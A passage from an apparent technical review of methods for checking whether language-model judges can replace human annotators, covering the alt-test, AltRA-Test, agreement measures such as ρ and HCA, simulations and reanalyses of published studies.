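| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
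| Alpha with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

GPT-4o mini passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. According to He and colleagues, it failed because fact-checking is difficult, but the results give little support for this. On PolitiFact the model changed alpha by only 0.002, and random labels came closer to passing than it did. One member out of 43 has little influence on a group's alpha, and the margin varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.030.

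A more basic flaw is that the t-tests treat each bootstrap sample as a separate observation. If the true difference is inside the margin, a researcher can therefore lower the p-values by drawing more samples, without collecting new labels. The p-values on MovieLens did tend to fall as the number of samples increased, which He and colleagues interpret as greater stability.

An accurate model can fail even a sound test when the annotators are noisy, because replacing one of them with the model raises alpha, possibly by more than the margin. Failing the model makes sense if the aim is to imitate people, including their inconsistency, but not if the aim is to get better labels.

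### AltRA-Test

AltRA-Test, Omar and colleagues' successor to the alt-test, uses panel substitution but lets a judge pass if it raises agreement. It also doesn't require a record of who gave which label, so it works on data where thousands of people each labelled a few items. Every item needs at least three human labels.

Each bootstrap round draws as many items as the dataset contains, with replacement. For each drawn item it picks $k$ human labels at random, normally three, and makes a copy of this panel in which the judge's label replaces one of them. The agreement across all the human panels is $R_h$ and across the mixed panels $R_m$, both usually measured with Krippendorff's alpha. The allowed loss of agreement is

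$$\varepsilon = c\,\frac{k_c}{k}\,(1-R_h)$$

where $c$ is 0.1 by default and $k_c$ is 3, the panel size for which Omar and colleagues chose that value. If people have an agreement of 0.60, the judge may lower it by up to 0.04. The judge passes if $R_m - R_h + \varepsilon$ is above zero in about 95% of the rounds, or more exactly if its 5th percentile is. Running more rounds makes this percentile more precise but doesn't make a pass systematically easier.

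The margin has a simpler interpretation in terms of pairs. In a panel of $k$ labels, a share $2/k$ of the pairs include the judge. Let $D_{hh}$ be the average disagreement between two people on the same item, and $D_{fh}$ the average disagreement between the judge and a person. Omar and colleagues show that if the judge uses each label as often as people do,

$$R_m - R_h = \frac{2}{k}\cdot\frac{D_{hh}-D_{fh}}{D_e}$$

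where $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Combining this with the margin, the panel size cancels out and the condition for passing becomes

$$D_{fh} < \left(1+\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)D_{hh}$$

With the default $c$ and enough items, a judge passes if it disagrees with a person at most 15% more than two people disagree with each other. This rule is much easier to explain than the alt-test's allowance, and it adapts to the task, but its margin is very generous when people hardly agree.

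Omar and colleagues recommend ranking judges by mean mixed-panel agreement, the average of $R_m$ over the bootstrap rounds. They advise comparing it only within one dataset and reporting it next to $R_h$. For judges with the same mix of labels, this is the same as ranking by average disagreement with people. The ranking therefore reflects the size of errors, if the distance function does, and gives no special credit for ties. A judge that always gives the dissenter's label on a two-to-one split scores lower than one that gives the majority's, although both have a ρ of 1.

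### The AltRA-Test simulations

The simulations by Omar and colleagues use the same noise model as those for the alt-test, with four labels and six annotators per item. The annotators' and the judge's noise levels each range from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. A judge counts as better if it is less noisy than the annotators and worse if it is noisier, so a good test should pass the better judges and fail the worse ones. Each step in noise corresponds to about six points of accuracy on average.

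With 200 items, 98% of the better judges passed, as did about 1% of the worse ones. The better judges' pass rate was 88% with 100 items and 94% with 150. False passes were most common at noise levels of 0.4 for the annotators and 0.5 for the judge, where 8% of the judges passed. Tasks with only two labels were harder, and 82% of the better judges passed with 200 items.

Omar and colleagues chose the default $c$ from these same simulations, so the 98% is for a test tuned to them. Their comparison with the alt-test is fairer, because they vary the margins of both tests and compare the tests at equal rates of false passes. AltRA-Test passes more of the better judges at any rate of false passes up to 5%, and its advantage is largest when there are few items. They suggest that it does better because it pools the labels, while the alt-test divides them among separate tests for each annotator. In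 simulations with balanced categories or graded scales, both tests could pass every better judge while keeping false passes below 5%, so the advantage matters less there.

The margin makes the test too easy to pass when people barely agree. A judge that gave random labels passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human alpha was below 0.05, but never when alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. A judge that always gave the most common label passed in at most 32% of runs, and only when alpha was near zero. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

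They also simulated shared mistakes by giving each item a decoy, a wrong label that annotators chose half of the time when they erred. The judge either favored the same decoys or didn't. The third test in the table is a version of the Statistical Turing Test that lets judges raise agreement.

| | Decoys affect people and judge: worse / better judges passing | Decoys affect only people: worse / better judges passing |
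|---|---|---|
| AltRA-Test | 2% / 100% | 2% / 91% |
| Alt-test | 1% / 98% | 18% / 90% |
| Turing Test, one-sided | 7% / 97% | 9% / 91% |

All three tests passed more of the better judges when those judges shared the annotators' mistakes, which is the same bias as in the example with judges A and B.

Some of the passes in the alt-test's 18% may be correct, so the failure may be less serious than it looks. Decoys make annotators less accurate at the same noise level, because a decoy is always wrong and a random draw is sometimes right. With noise of 0.4 and decoys, annotators are right about 68% of the time on average. A judge with noise of 0.5 and no decoys is right about 70% of the time, yet it counts as worse. When the annotators' noise is 0.3 and the judge's is 0.4, they are equally accurate. AltRA-Test's low rate may therefore partly reflect judges that failed because they didn't repeat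 the annotators' mistakes.

### AltRA-Test on real data

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with up to 300 items from each. With step-by-step reasoning as the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When each model used its best prompt, they passed in 95. The dataset usually mattered more than the model. Every model passed on restaurant ratings from CEBaB, and none passed on ratings of loneliness, where people had an alpha of 0.90.

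Only nine of the datasets had enough labels from identifiable annotators for the alt-test. On these, the two tests gave the same verdict in 68 of 94 cases. Models passed 44 times under AltRA-Test and 42 times under the alt-test with an allowance of 0.1. At those pass rates, about half of the verdicts would match by chance, so kappa is only 0.44. On EPIC, a dataset about irony, nine models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. On DICES-350, which covers the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the alt-test.

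On SummEval, the choice of test changes which judge ranks higher. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passed the alt-test against all three experts, while GPT-5.6 Terra passed against only one. But GPT-5.6 Terra had the higher mean mixed-panel agreement, at 0.56 compared with 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. Neither passed AltRA-Test, because people alone had an agreement of 0.60. Without known correct answers, these results can't settle which test is right.

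CIFAR-10H does have such answers. It contains small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with labels from many people as well as the original labels, which Omar and colleagues treat as correct. On the items they used, people were right 94% of the time on average. Nine of the 45 combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate. Eight of those nine passed AltRA-Test, and none of the other 36 did.

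The result is encouraging, but the check was fairly easy. Annotators agree so well on these photographs that a model's agreement with them is nearly the same as its accuracy. The models also differed widely in performance. Judging by the agreement scores, all eight passes came from Gemini models, and no other model came close to the threshold. A harder check would use a task on which annotators are often wrong and the models are about as good as the annotators.

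### Whether the simulations test rankings

Neither set of simulations tests how well ρ ranks judges. Calderon and colleagues plot ρ for each noise level, and Omar and colleagues count correct and incorrect passes. To test this, one would give two judges different known accuracies, have them label the same items, and count how often each measure ranks the more accurate one first. Nobody seems to have done this for mean mixed-panel agreement either.

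For the simplest case, the answer can be worked out without a simulation. Suppose there are two labels and three annotators, each wrong on 20% of items, with all mistakes independent. On a two-to-one split, no judge can lose to any annotator, so every judge gets full credit. Differences in ρ come only from the items on which all three annotators agree. The table shows what happens to a true lead of five points under four measures, and roughly how many items each measure needs compared with perfect labels:

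| Measure | Measured lead, in points | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against one annotator | 3.0 | 2.8 times |
| Accuracy against the majority label | 4.0 | 1.6 times |
| Average share of annotators who agree with the judge | 3.0 | 1.6 times |
| ρ | 2.5 | 2.0 times |

All four measures rank the better judge first on average, so random mistakes alone don't make ρ misleading. But ρ needs about 28% more items than accuracy against the majority label, because it ignores the split items, which are noisier than the unanimous ones but still contain some information. Mean mixed-panel agreement should do about as well as the third measure when the judges use the labels equally often. In this case, at least, there is no reason to prefer ρ to plain accuracy for ranking.

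### Estimating annotators' mistakes

Instead of treating human labels as correct, one can try to estimate how often each person is wrong. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, do this for comparisons of two responses, where the possible verdicts are A, tie and B. Their model assumes that each pair has hidden probabilities for the three verdicts:

$$\pi = \mathrm{softmax}(\theta,\ \tau,\ -\theta)$$

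The softmax function turns the three numbers into probabilities that add up to one. A positive θ favours response A, and a large τ favours a tie. Each annotator has a separate confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each reported label for each hidden verdict. For example, an annotator who rarely reports ties would have a high probability of reporting A or B when the hidden verdict is a tie.

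A single parameter, β, represents an automated judge's preference for the response that comes first. The judge evaluates every pair in both orders. The log-odds that it prefers A to B are $2\theta + 2\beta$ when A comes first and $2\theta - 2\beta$ when B does. Averaging the two gives $2\theta$, and taking half their difference gives $2\beta$, so we can separate a preference for response A from a preference for the first position.

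The program processes one pair at a time. It estimates the hidden verdict from all the labels and the current error rates, then uses that verdict to update the error rates. Because it has no correct answers, it must start by assuming that annotators are more likely to report the hidden verdict than any other particular label.

On 1,000 synthetic pairs with two annotators and two judges, the estimated confusion matrices were close to the true ones. The estimates of β were 0.01 for a judge with no position bias and 1.40 for one built to have it. At 1.40, a judge would choose the first of two equally good responses about 16 times as often as the second. Removing the correction for position bias made the model much worse at predicting new labels, lowering the average log-likelihood of the test data by 0.54. Removing the correction for annotators' mistakes lowered it by only 0.03.

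SummEval was a harder test. Zhang and colleagues turned its ratings into pairwise comparisons, used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and predicted each annotator's labels from everyone else's. Accuracy was 65.3% for the experts, compared with 44.8% for a majority vote, and 42.3% for the crowdworkers, compared with 64.7% for a majority vote. When they left out GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell to 43.7% for the experts and rose to 68.9% for the crowdworkers.

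The model assumes one set of hidden probabilities per pair, but SummEval's experts and crowdworkers give almost unrelated ratings. GPT-4o-mini's ratings agree more with the experts', so including it moves the estimated verdicts towards theirs. Zhang and colleagues see this as a trade-off between the groups. An estimated verdict therefore also depends on which raters are on the panel, much as a majority label does.

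If the estimated verdicts replace majority labels when comparing judges, the model that produces them should leave out every judge under comparison. Otherwise a judge's own answers help determine the verdicts it is scored against, which gives it the same unfair advantage that an annotator has when their vote counts towards the majority. Shared mistakes would still be a problem, because the model treats annotators' mistakes as independent. If most annotators make the same mistake, their answer will count as strong evidence for the wrong verdict.

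## Results on annotated datasets and in published studies

On real data, ρ usually ranks judges in nearly the same order as accuracy or correlation. This agreement supports ρ as a measure of quality, but it also means that using ρ would seldom change which judge researchers pick.

### Ten datasets and six models

Calderon and colleagues ran the alt-test on ten datasets with between 3 and 50 annotators each. The annotations are categories in five datasets, numeric ratings in four and free text in one, and the subjects range from restaurant reviews to chatbot answers for queer teenagers. The judges were six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-v3. Llama and Mistral couldn't process images, so they were tested on only eight of the datasets. With a plain prompt, 25 of the 56 combinations of judge and dataset passed, and eight datasets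 had at least one judge that passed.

On the categorical datasets, the rankings by accuracy and by ρ had an average Kendall correlation of 0.92. Six judges form 15 pairs, so on average the two rankings disagreed on the order of fewer than one pair. On the other datasets, the average correlation was 0.84, excluding SummEval, where lopsided ratings made the correlation negative. The same judge ranked first under both measures on eight of the ten datasets.

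This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the judges differed a lot in accuracy. On the sentiment of restaurant reviews, their accuracies ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, and almost any sensible measure would rank Mistral-v3 last.

A pooled score can also hide large differences between parts of a task. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed against all six annotators of skin lesion images, with a ρ of 0.81. When Calderon and colleagues split the task into its five features, the model passed against all the annotators on the bluish glow and the number of colours, but against only one on asymmetry and none on the irregularity of the border. The smaller samples explain some of the failures, but the model's correlation with people was also much lower on the border (0.17) than on the glow (0.58). Omar and colleagues, who tested newer models, likewise advise validating a judge for each task.

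Calderon and colleagues also compared four ways of prompting on five of the datasets: a plain prompt, a prompt with four worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, and a majority vote over several models and prompts. They write that worked examples improved nearly all the judges, but ρ rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 2. The largest gains were on SummEval. On the answers to queer teenagers, examples lowered GPT-4o's ρ from 0.82 to 0.75 and its average ω from 0.55 to 0.03. Step-by-step reasoning made the judges worse in 45% of cases.

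### Where ρ and the usual measures differ

The table shows three datasets where the choice of measure matters. The usual measure is accuracy for MT-Bench, Pearson correlation for 10K Prompts (ratings of how good a chatbot prompt is) and average text similarity for KiloGram (the tangram descriptions).

| Dataset | Judge | Usual measure | ρ | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0 |
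| MT-Bench | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0 |
| MT-Bench | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0 |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4o-mini | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 10K Prompts | GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10K Prompts | GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| KiloGram | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| KiloGram | GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| KiloGram | GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| KiloGram | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

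MT-Bench items have 2.05 labels on average, so nearly every comparison holds out one of two people. If the two people disagree, the judge can't lose, because the held-out person doesn't match the other one either. If they agree, the judge must give the same verdict or lose to both. This gives a simple approximation:

$$\rho \approx 1 - A(1-m)$$

Here $A$ is the share of items on which the two people agree, and $m$ is the share of those items on which the judge gives the same verdict. With $A$ = 0.66, GPT-4o's ρ of 0.77 corresponds to an $m$ of about 0.65. The two Gemini models have the same accuracy, but $m$ is about 0.64 for Pro and 0.58 for Flash. ρ is therefore a sensible measure on this dataset, because it measures how often the judge agrees with people when people agree with each other. With only 120 items, each ρ has a standard error of about 0.04, so the order of these four judges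 is uncertain under either measure.

On 10K Prompts, GPT-4o's correlation is higher by 0.01, but GPT-4o-mini's ρ is higher by 0.04. Each prompt has 2.26 ratings on average. If two people rate a prompt 2 and 4, any score from 2 to 4 cannot lose, so a judge can raise its ρ by staying near the middle of the scale. This may explain GPT-4o-mini's lead in ρ, but a constant offset in GPT-4o's scores would have the same effect. Both models correlate with people slightly better than people do with each other (0.41).

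KiloGram shows the advantage of ρ most clearly. The four average similarities are nearly tied, between 0.77 and 0.79, while ρ ranges from 0.43 to 0.61. The scale of the similarity scores also depends on the embedding model. The average similarity between two people is 0.28, 0.51, 0.65 and 0.78 with the four models. Because ρ uses only the order of the similarities, Gemini 1.5 Flash's ρ stays between 0.53 and 0.61 with all four, always above the baseline of about 0.50. The order of the weaker judges still depends on the embedding model. Gemini 1.5 Pro trails GPT-4o with three of the models and leads it, 0.48 to 0.43, with the fourth.

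### How ω changes with the allowance and the number of items

GPT-4o's ω of 0 on MT-Bench doesn't show that it is far worse than the experts. It lost 23% of its comparisons. If it agreed with one or the other of the two people on two thirds of the items they disagreed on, as random verdicts would, it won about 11% and trailed by 0.12. That gap is within the allowance of 0.2, but with 82 items per expert the p-value would be about 0.10, and GPT-4o would need roughly 180 items per expert to pass.

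Whether a judge passes often depends on the allowance, with three exceptions. On SummEval and, for Gemini 1.5 Pro, on KiloGram, an allowance above 0.3 wasn't always enough to pass. On the restaurant star ratings, a judge could pass even with an allowance below 0.05.

To study sample size, Calderon and colleagues drew random subsets with three annotators each and tested the best judge for each dataset. With an allowance ε of 0.2, the best judge usually began to pass before 100 items, and in half the cases before 50. With ε at 0.1, it typically needed twice as many. The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the judge's true shortfall and ε, so halving ε would quadruple the number for a judge exactly level with the annotators. The observed doubling suggests that the best judges were ahead of the annotators by roughly 0.14. On three datasets, including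 MT-Bench, the best judge failed at every sample size.

The next table compares the full datasets with averages over 100 random subsets of three annotators and 100 items:

| Dataset and judge | ω, full data | ω, subsets | ρ, full data | ρ, subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX, GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| WAX, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 10K Prompts, GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
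| 10K Prompts, GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Answers to queer teenagers, GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

In the first four rows, ω falls by about half or more, while ρ changes by 0.03 or 0.04. The number of items shouldn't change ρ on average, so these small shifts probably occur because the subsets also have fewer annotators and draw on at most 300 items per dataset.

A small change to the judge can also change ω a lot. In the MT-Bench subsets, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its average ω from 0.16 to 0.40, although ρ rose only from 0.78 to 0.79 and accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

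### Is ρ easier to interpret?

Calderon and colleagues claim that ρ is easier to interpret than F1, kappa or a correlation, and GPT-4o's ρ of 0.77 on MT-Bench is a good test of this. This score means that if we pick an expert at random, and then a random item that the expert labelled, there is a 77% chance that GPT-4o's verdict matches the remaining experts' verdicts at least as well as that expert's does.

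GPT-4o's ρ of 0.77 includes ties, which make up most of the comparisons, so it is not the share of items on which GPT-4o beats an expert. It also doesn't measure how often GPT-4o is right or how often it agrees with people. Nor does it show that GPT-4o is as good as an expert. Two experts agree on 66% of items, and the ties this produces would give a typical expert a ρ of at least 0.83. Choosing among the three verdicts at random would still give about 0.56.

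The complement of ρ is easier to explain. GPT-4o lost 23% of its comparisons, and a typical expert would lose at most 17%. Accuracy is simpler still, because saying that GPT-4o gave the majority verdict on 68% of items involves no held-out expert. The claim that ρ is easier to interpret than other measures is therefore fair for F1 and for kappa and correlation, which aren't probabilities of anything a reader can picture, but it is much weaker for accuracy. No version of ρ is easy to interpret without a human baseline.

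No study seems to have tested how readers understand ρ, but published papers offer indirect evidence that even researchers who use the alt-test can misread it. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) compared a judge with three graduate students on two sets of questions, one of 74 and one of 72. The judge passed every time, and the paper concludes that it outperformed the humans. A pass shows that only if the allowance is zero. The paper also gives the judge's and the human's advantage rates, so readers can compare them to see who was ahead.

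*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, calls an allowance of 0.20 "stricter" than one of 0.15, but 0.20 is more lenient.

### 288 readers with ten pairs each

*STATe-of-Thoughts* asked participants to choose the more persuasive of two arguments for banning single-use plastics, with no option to declare a tie. The judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with the majority on 36 of the 50 pairs (72%). Two participants agreed with each other only 56% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. Each participant rated too few pairs to calculate ω, but the judge's ρ was 0.84.

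Each pair had nearly 58 votes, so the judge could lose only by going against the majority, and then only to participants who had voted with it. On the 14 pairs where it did so, it lost to a little over half of them. From the published figures we can work out roughly what other judges would have scored:

| Judge | ρ |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.67 |
| Typical participant | 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.84 |
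| Always with the majority | 1.00 |

GPT-5-mini was therefore somewhat better than a typical participant, winning about 23% of comparisons and losing 16%. This result is useful, but the 84% score is much less impressive than it sounds because a coin flip scores 67%.

The study grouped the pairs by difficulty, measured as the gap between the judge's own earlier scores. The judge's ρ was 0.86 on the closest pairs and 0.82 on the most distant ones, although it matched the majority slightly more often on the distant pairs (75% against 71%). The study's explanation is that people were more consistent on the distant pairs, but two participants agreed 58% of the time in both groups. More likely, votes were almost evenly split on the few close pairs that the judge missed, so those misses lowered its ρ only slightly. Each group contains only four or five misses, too few to support any conclusion about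 difficulty.

### Law exams and student essays

Nagl and colleagues tested six automated judges on German law exams, which people grade inconsistently. They chose 45 solutions: 15 from people working alone, 15 from people using AI and 15 from language models. Five reviewers shared the grading, and each solution received three blind reviews.

On the 30 solutions that people had written, with or without AI, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed with an ω of 0.60, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed with 0.40. With five reviewers, ω moves in steps of 0.20, so the passing and failing models were one reviewer apart. Each reviewer had graded between 7 and 21 solutions, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's ω ran from 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues therefore describe the two passes as promising rather than established, although their abstract mentions the passes without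 the interval.

GPT-5.4-mini's ω dropped to 0 on the solutions written by language models. Nagl and colleagues see this as a sign that judges don't favour text from models like themselves. The evidence is weak because there were half as many of these solutions, about nine per reviewer, and a judge of the same quality would pass less often with a smaller sample. The judge's correlation with the reviewers also fell, from 0.76 to 0.64, so some of the drop in ω may reflect weaker agreement with them.

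Simpler measures are more informative with so few items. Over all 45 solutions, GPT-5.4-mini's score differed from the reviewers' mean by an average of 10.8 points out of 100. The highest and lowest of the three reviews were 23.9 points apart on average. If reviewers' scores vary roughly normally, a fourth reviewer would be about 13 points from the mean of the other three. By this estimate, the judge is about as close to the panel as another reviewer would be, perhaps a little closer. For pass/fail decisions, the judge's kappa was 0.60.

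In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used the alt-test on a larger scale to see whether models could grade economics and medicine students. They had 631 answers in German, each graded by two to five people, and 103 grading criteria. To protect the students' data, they used only open-weight models run locally. At least one combination of model and prompt passed the test on 90 of the 103 criteria. On 91 criteria, replacing a human rater with the best combination maintained or raised the group's agreement.

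These figures describe the best combination of model and prompt for each criterion, and most criteria had about 50 combinations. The alt-test corrects for comparing a judge with several annotators, but not for trying several judges. Luck can't explain most of the passes, since 2,423 of the 5,787 tests succeeded. But the winning combination for each criterion probably looks better than it is, so it would be sensible to check it on new answers before using it.

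Some criteria were also very easy to pass. One asks whether the student made a serious attempt, and the raters answered yes 94% of the time. Like the judge that gives every SummEval summary a 5, a program that always answered yes would normally pass, even with an allowance of 0.15. Baumartz and colleagues report agreement scores next to the alt-test results and advise continuing to check against human ratings.

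Other papers use the alt-test only to justify using a model as an annotator. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, studied how language models represent concepts internally. They had GPT-5-mini label each group of internal states they found as broad or narrow, and the variation within it as semantic or syntactic. They used the alt-test to check these labels against graduate students' labels and reported the results in an appendix. This is close to what Calderon and colleagues designed the test for, since the aim was to decide whether one model could label the rest of the data, not to rank judges.

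### Placing judges on the human scale

The second step of Judge's Verdict, described earlier, compares judges with people without counting wins on each item. The judges and annotators graded 1,994 answers from six question-answering datasets as wrong, partly right or right. For the 36 judges above the correlation threshold, Han and colleagues calculated

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

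where $\kappa_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's average kappa with the three annotators, and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. They called 23 judges with a $z$ between −1 and 1 "human-like". Four more had a $z$ above 1, and these they called "super-consistent", which could mean that the judges are more reliable than people or that they oversimplify.

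This method has advantages over ρ. Ties don't inflate kappa, the human baseline is part of the score, and nobody has to choose a cost allowance. But three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three numbers, and it measures how much people differ, not how uncertain a judge's kappa is. The published values imply a standard deviation of only about 0.02 to 0.03. Small differences in kappa therefore move a judge from one category to another, and the cut-off matters as much as ε does in the alt-test. The cut-off of 1 puts 27 judges in the top tier, whereas 0.5 would put 18 there and 1.96 would put 33.

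The human mean is also unclear. Han and colleagues give the average kappa between people as 0.801, but a Qwen model with a kappa of 0.780 has a $z$ of −0.04, which implies a mean of about 0.78. They say the human average changes with the model in the group, so it presumably includes people's agreement with that model. If so, a poor judge lowers the standard it has to meet. Fixing the human mean at 0.801 would avoid this, and several judges now in the top tier would probably drop out of it.

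## When human annotators disagree with one another

Two people can label an item differently because one of them was careless or because both labels are reasonable. An annotator who misread a sentence would probably change their answer on a second reading, while one who finds a joke offensive when a colleague doesn't would probably give the same answer again. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines random errors as those that don't recur when people repeat the labelling. Asking annotators to relabel a sample therefore helps distinguish these cases, although a person can also repeat a mistake.

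If annotators disagree because of random errors, collecting more labels makes the majority label more likely to be correct. If they disagree because more than one answer is defensible, more labels will not produce a single correct answer, and the majority label only records which view was more common on that panel.

### Pooled labels and single ratings

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with a pooled label (a majority, mean or median) to the average agreement between two people. This favours the judge, because individual quirks partly cancel in a pooled label, making it easier to agree with than one person's ratings.

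Suppose all annotators' ratings have the same spread, any two annotators have a correlation of $r$, and the judge also has a correlation of $r$ with each of them. The judge is then statistically just another annotator, but its correlation with the mean of $k$ annotators is

$$\frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}}$$

Suppose the ratings of any two annotators correlate at $r$ = 0.40. A judge that agrees with each annotator equally well would correlate at 0.57 with the pooled ratings of six annotators, so it would seem far better than people if 0.57 were compared with 0.40. A matched baseline removes most of this difference by holding out each annotator in turn and comparing that person with the pooled ratings of the others. The baseline here would be 0.55, slightly below 0.57 because it pools five people instead of six. The alt-test removes the remaining difference by comparing the judge and the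 held-out annotator with the same remaining people.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, measured the effect in software engineering. (They are a different group from the one behind the Statistical Turing Test.) They reanalysed three datasets, in each case with the judge that the original study had found best:

- GPT-4-turbo rated 1,163 summaries of computer code, each with three human ratings.
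- GPT-4 rated 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six volunteers had rated how well each message explained what changed and why.
- Mistral Large rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code, which nine students had also rated.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for five of their nine comparisons, with the median as the pooled label:

| Ratings | Between people | Held-out person and the rest | Judge and the panel |
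|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, adequacy of content (Java) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Summaries, adequacy of content (Python) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

In the last two rows, the judge seems better than people only when the baseline isn't matched. People were ahead of the judge in all nine comparisons, though the difference for readability wasn't statistically significant. The formula above is for correlations, but its predictions of 0.80 and 0.40 are close to the matched baselines in those two rows.

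The results changed little when He et al. replaced the older judges with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8, or with either of two methods in which several AI agents work together. Each agreed with the pooled label more closely than the older judge did in at most four of the nine comparisons. The clearest exception was CodeVisionary, in which agents negotiate a score. It reached 0.52 on readability, and its lead over a held-out student was significant when both were compared with the same eight ratings.

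### Disputed items

He and colleagues then grouped the items by how well people agreed on them. A code summary counted as disputed if all three ratings differed, and a commit message if its highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart. About half of the commit messages were disputed, while the share of disputed summaries ranged from 3% to 12%, depending on the language and the quality rated.

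On the disputed "why" ratings, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the panel, while people had 0.40 with each other. The matched baseline, which compares a held-out person with the panel, was 0.57, so most of GPT-4's lead came from the panel being a smoother target than an individual. On disputed ratings of a summary's content, GPT-4-turbo reached 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the matched baseline was close to zero.

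This happens because of how the items were chosen. Suppose three equally good people answer yes/no questions, and we keep only the items on which the first two disagree. Those two never agree with each other on these items. The third person must agree with one of them on every item, and so agrees with each of them half of the time on average. The third person looks much better than the others only because we didn't use that person's answers to choose the items, and a judge has the same advantage.

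He and colleagues check for this by having one annotator act as the judge and using only the remaining annotators to select the disputed items and calculate the baseline. On the disputed content ratings, this human judge had a lead of 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead on the same summaries and against the same two raters was smaller, at 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

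As a second control, the six annotators can be split in half, with three people's ratings used to select the disputed items and the other three's used for comparison. On the "why" ratings, GPT-4's lead averaged 0.03 across the 20 possible splits. In another check, GPT-4 and each held-out volunteer were compared with the same five people. The volunteers were ahead by 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero. GPT-4 was therefore about as good as one more volunteer on these messages.

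Selecting items where everyone agrees also distorts results, this time against the judge. If the three people in the yes/no example are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the third agrees with the first two only 76% of the time when those two agree. On the selected items, the third agrees with them every time by definition.

This affects the results of Elangovan and colleagues, who recommended grouping items by human certainty before He and colleagues did. One of their datasets was MNLI, in which five people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With a Claude Sonnet model as the judge, Krippendorff's alpha was as follows:

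| Items | Share of items | Between people | Judge and majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Elangovan and colleagues argue that the judge's overall figures make it look as good as a person only because some items are disputed. They show with synthetic data that even random labels can seem to match people if enough items are disputed. They are right about disputed items, but the gap between the judge and people on unanimous items is also partly an illusion. The annotators who agreed on those items score 1.00 by definition, and another person would score lower. On commit messages where five volunteers agreed, the sixth reached only 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still significantly below both figures, so some of the gap there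 was real.

These problems matter much less when choosing between two judges. Neither judge's labels help select the items, and both judges are scored against the same pooled label, so a head-to-head win rate within each group is fair to both. The win rate can also show that one judge is better on clear items and the other on disputed ones. ρ is less suitable here, because no judge can lose on a yes/no item with a two-to-one split.

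For readers who want one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement:

$$\mathrm{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (R_i - J_i)}{\sum_i w_i (R_i - H_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\ R_i - H_i)$$

For item $i$, $J_i$ is the judge's average distance from the annotators, $H_i$ is the annotators' average distance from each other, and $R_i$ is the expected distance for random ratings drawn at their overall frequencies. Scores are scaled so that random ratings get 0 and a judge that is as close to the annotators as they are to each other gets 1. On the "why" ratings, GPT-4 scored 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.76.

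But the weights favour items on which the annotators happened to agree, which brings back the selection problem. With three annotators who are each right on 80% of balanced yes/no items, only unanimous items have weight, and an equally good fourth annotator would score 0.58. HCA is therefore better for comparing judges with each other than with people.

### Two panels, two results

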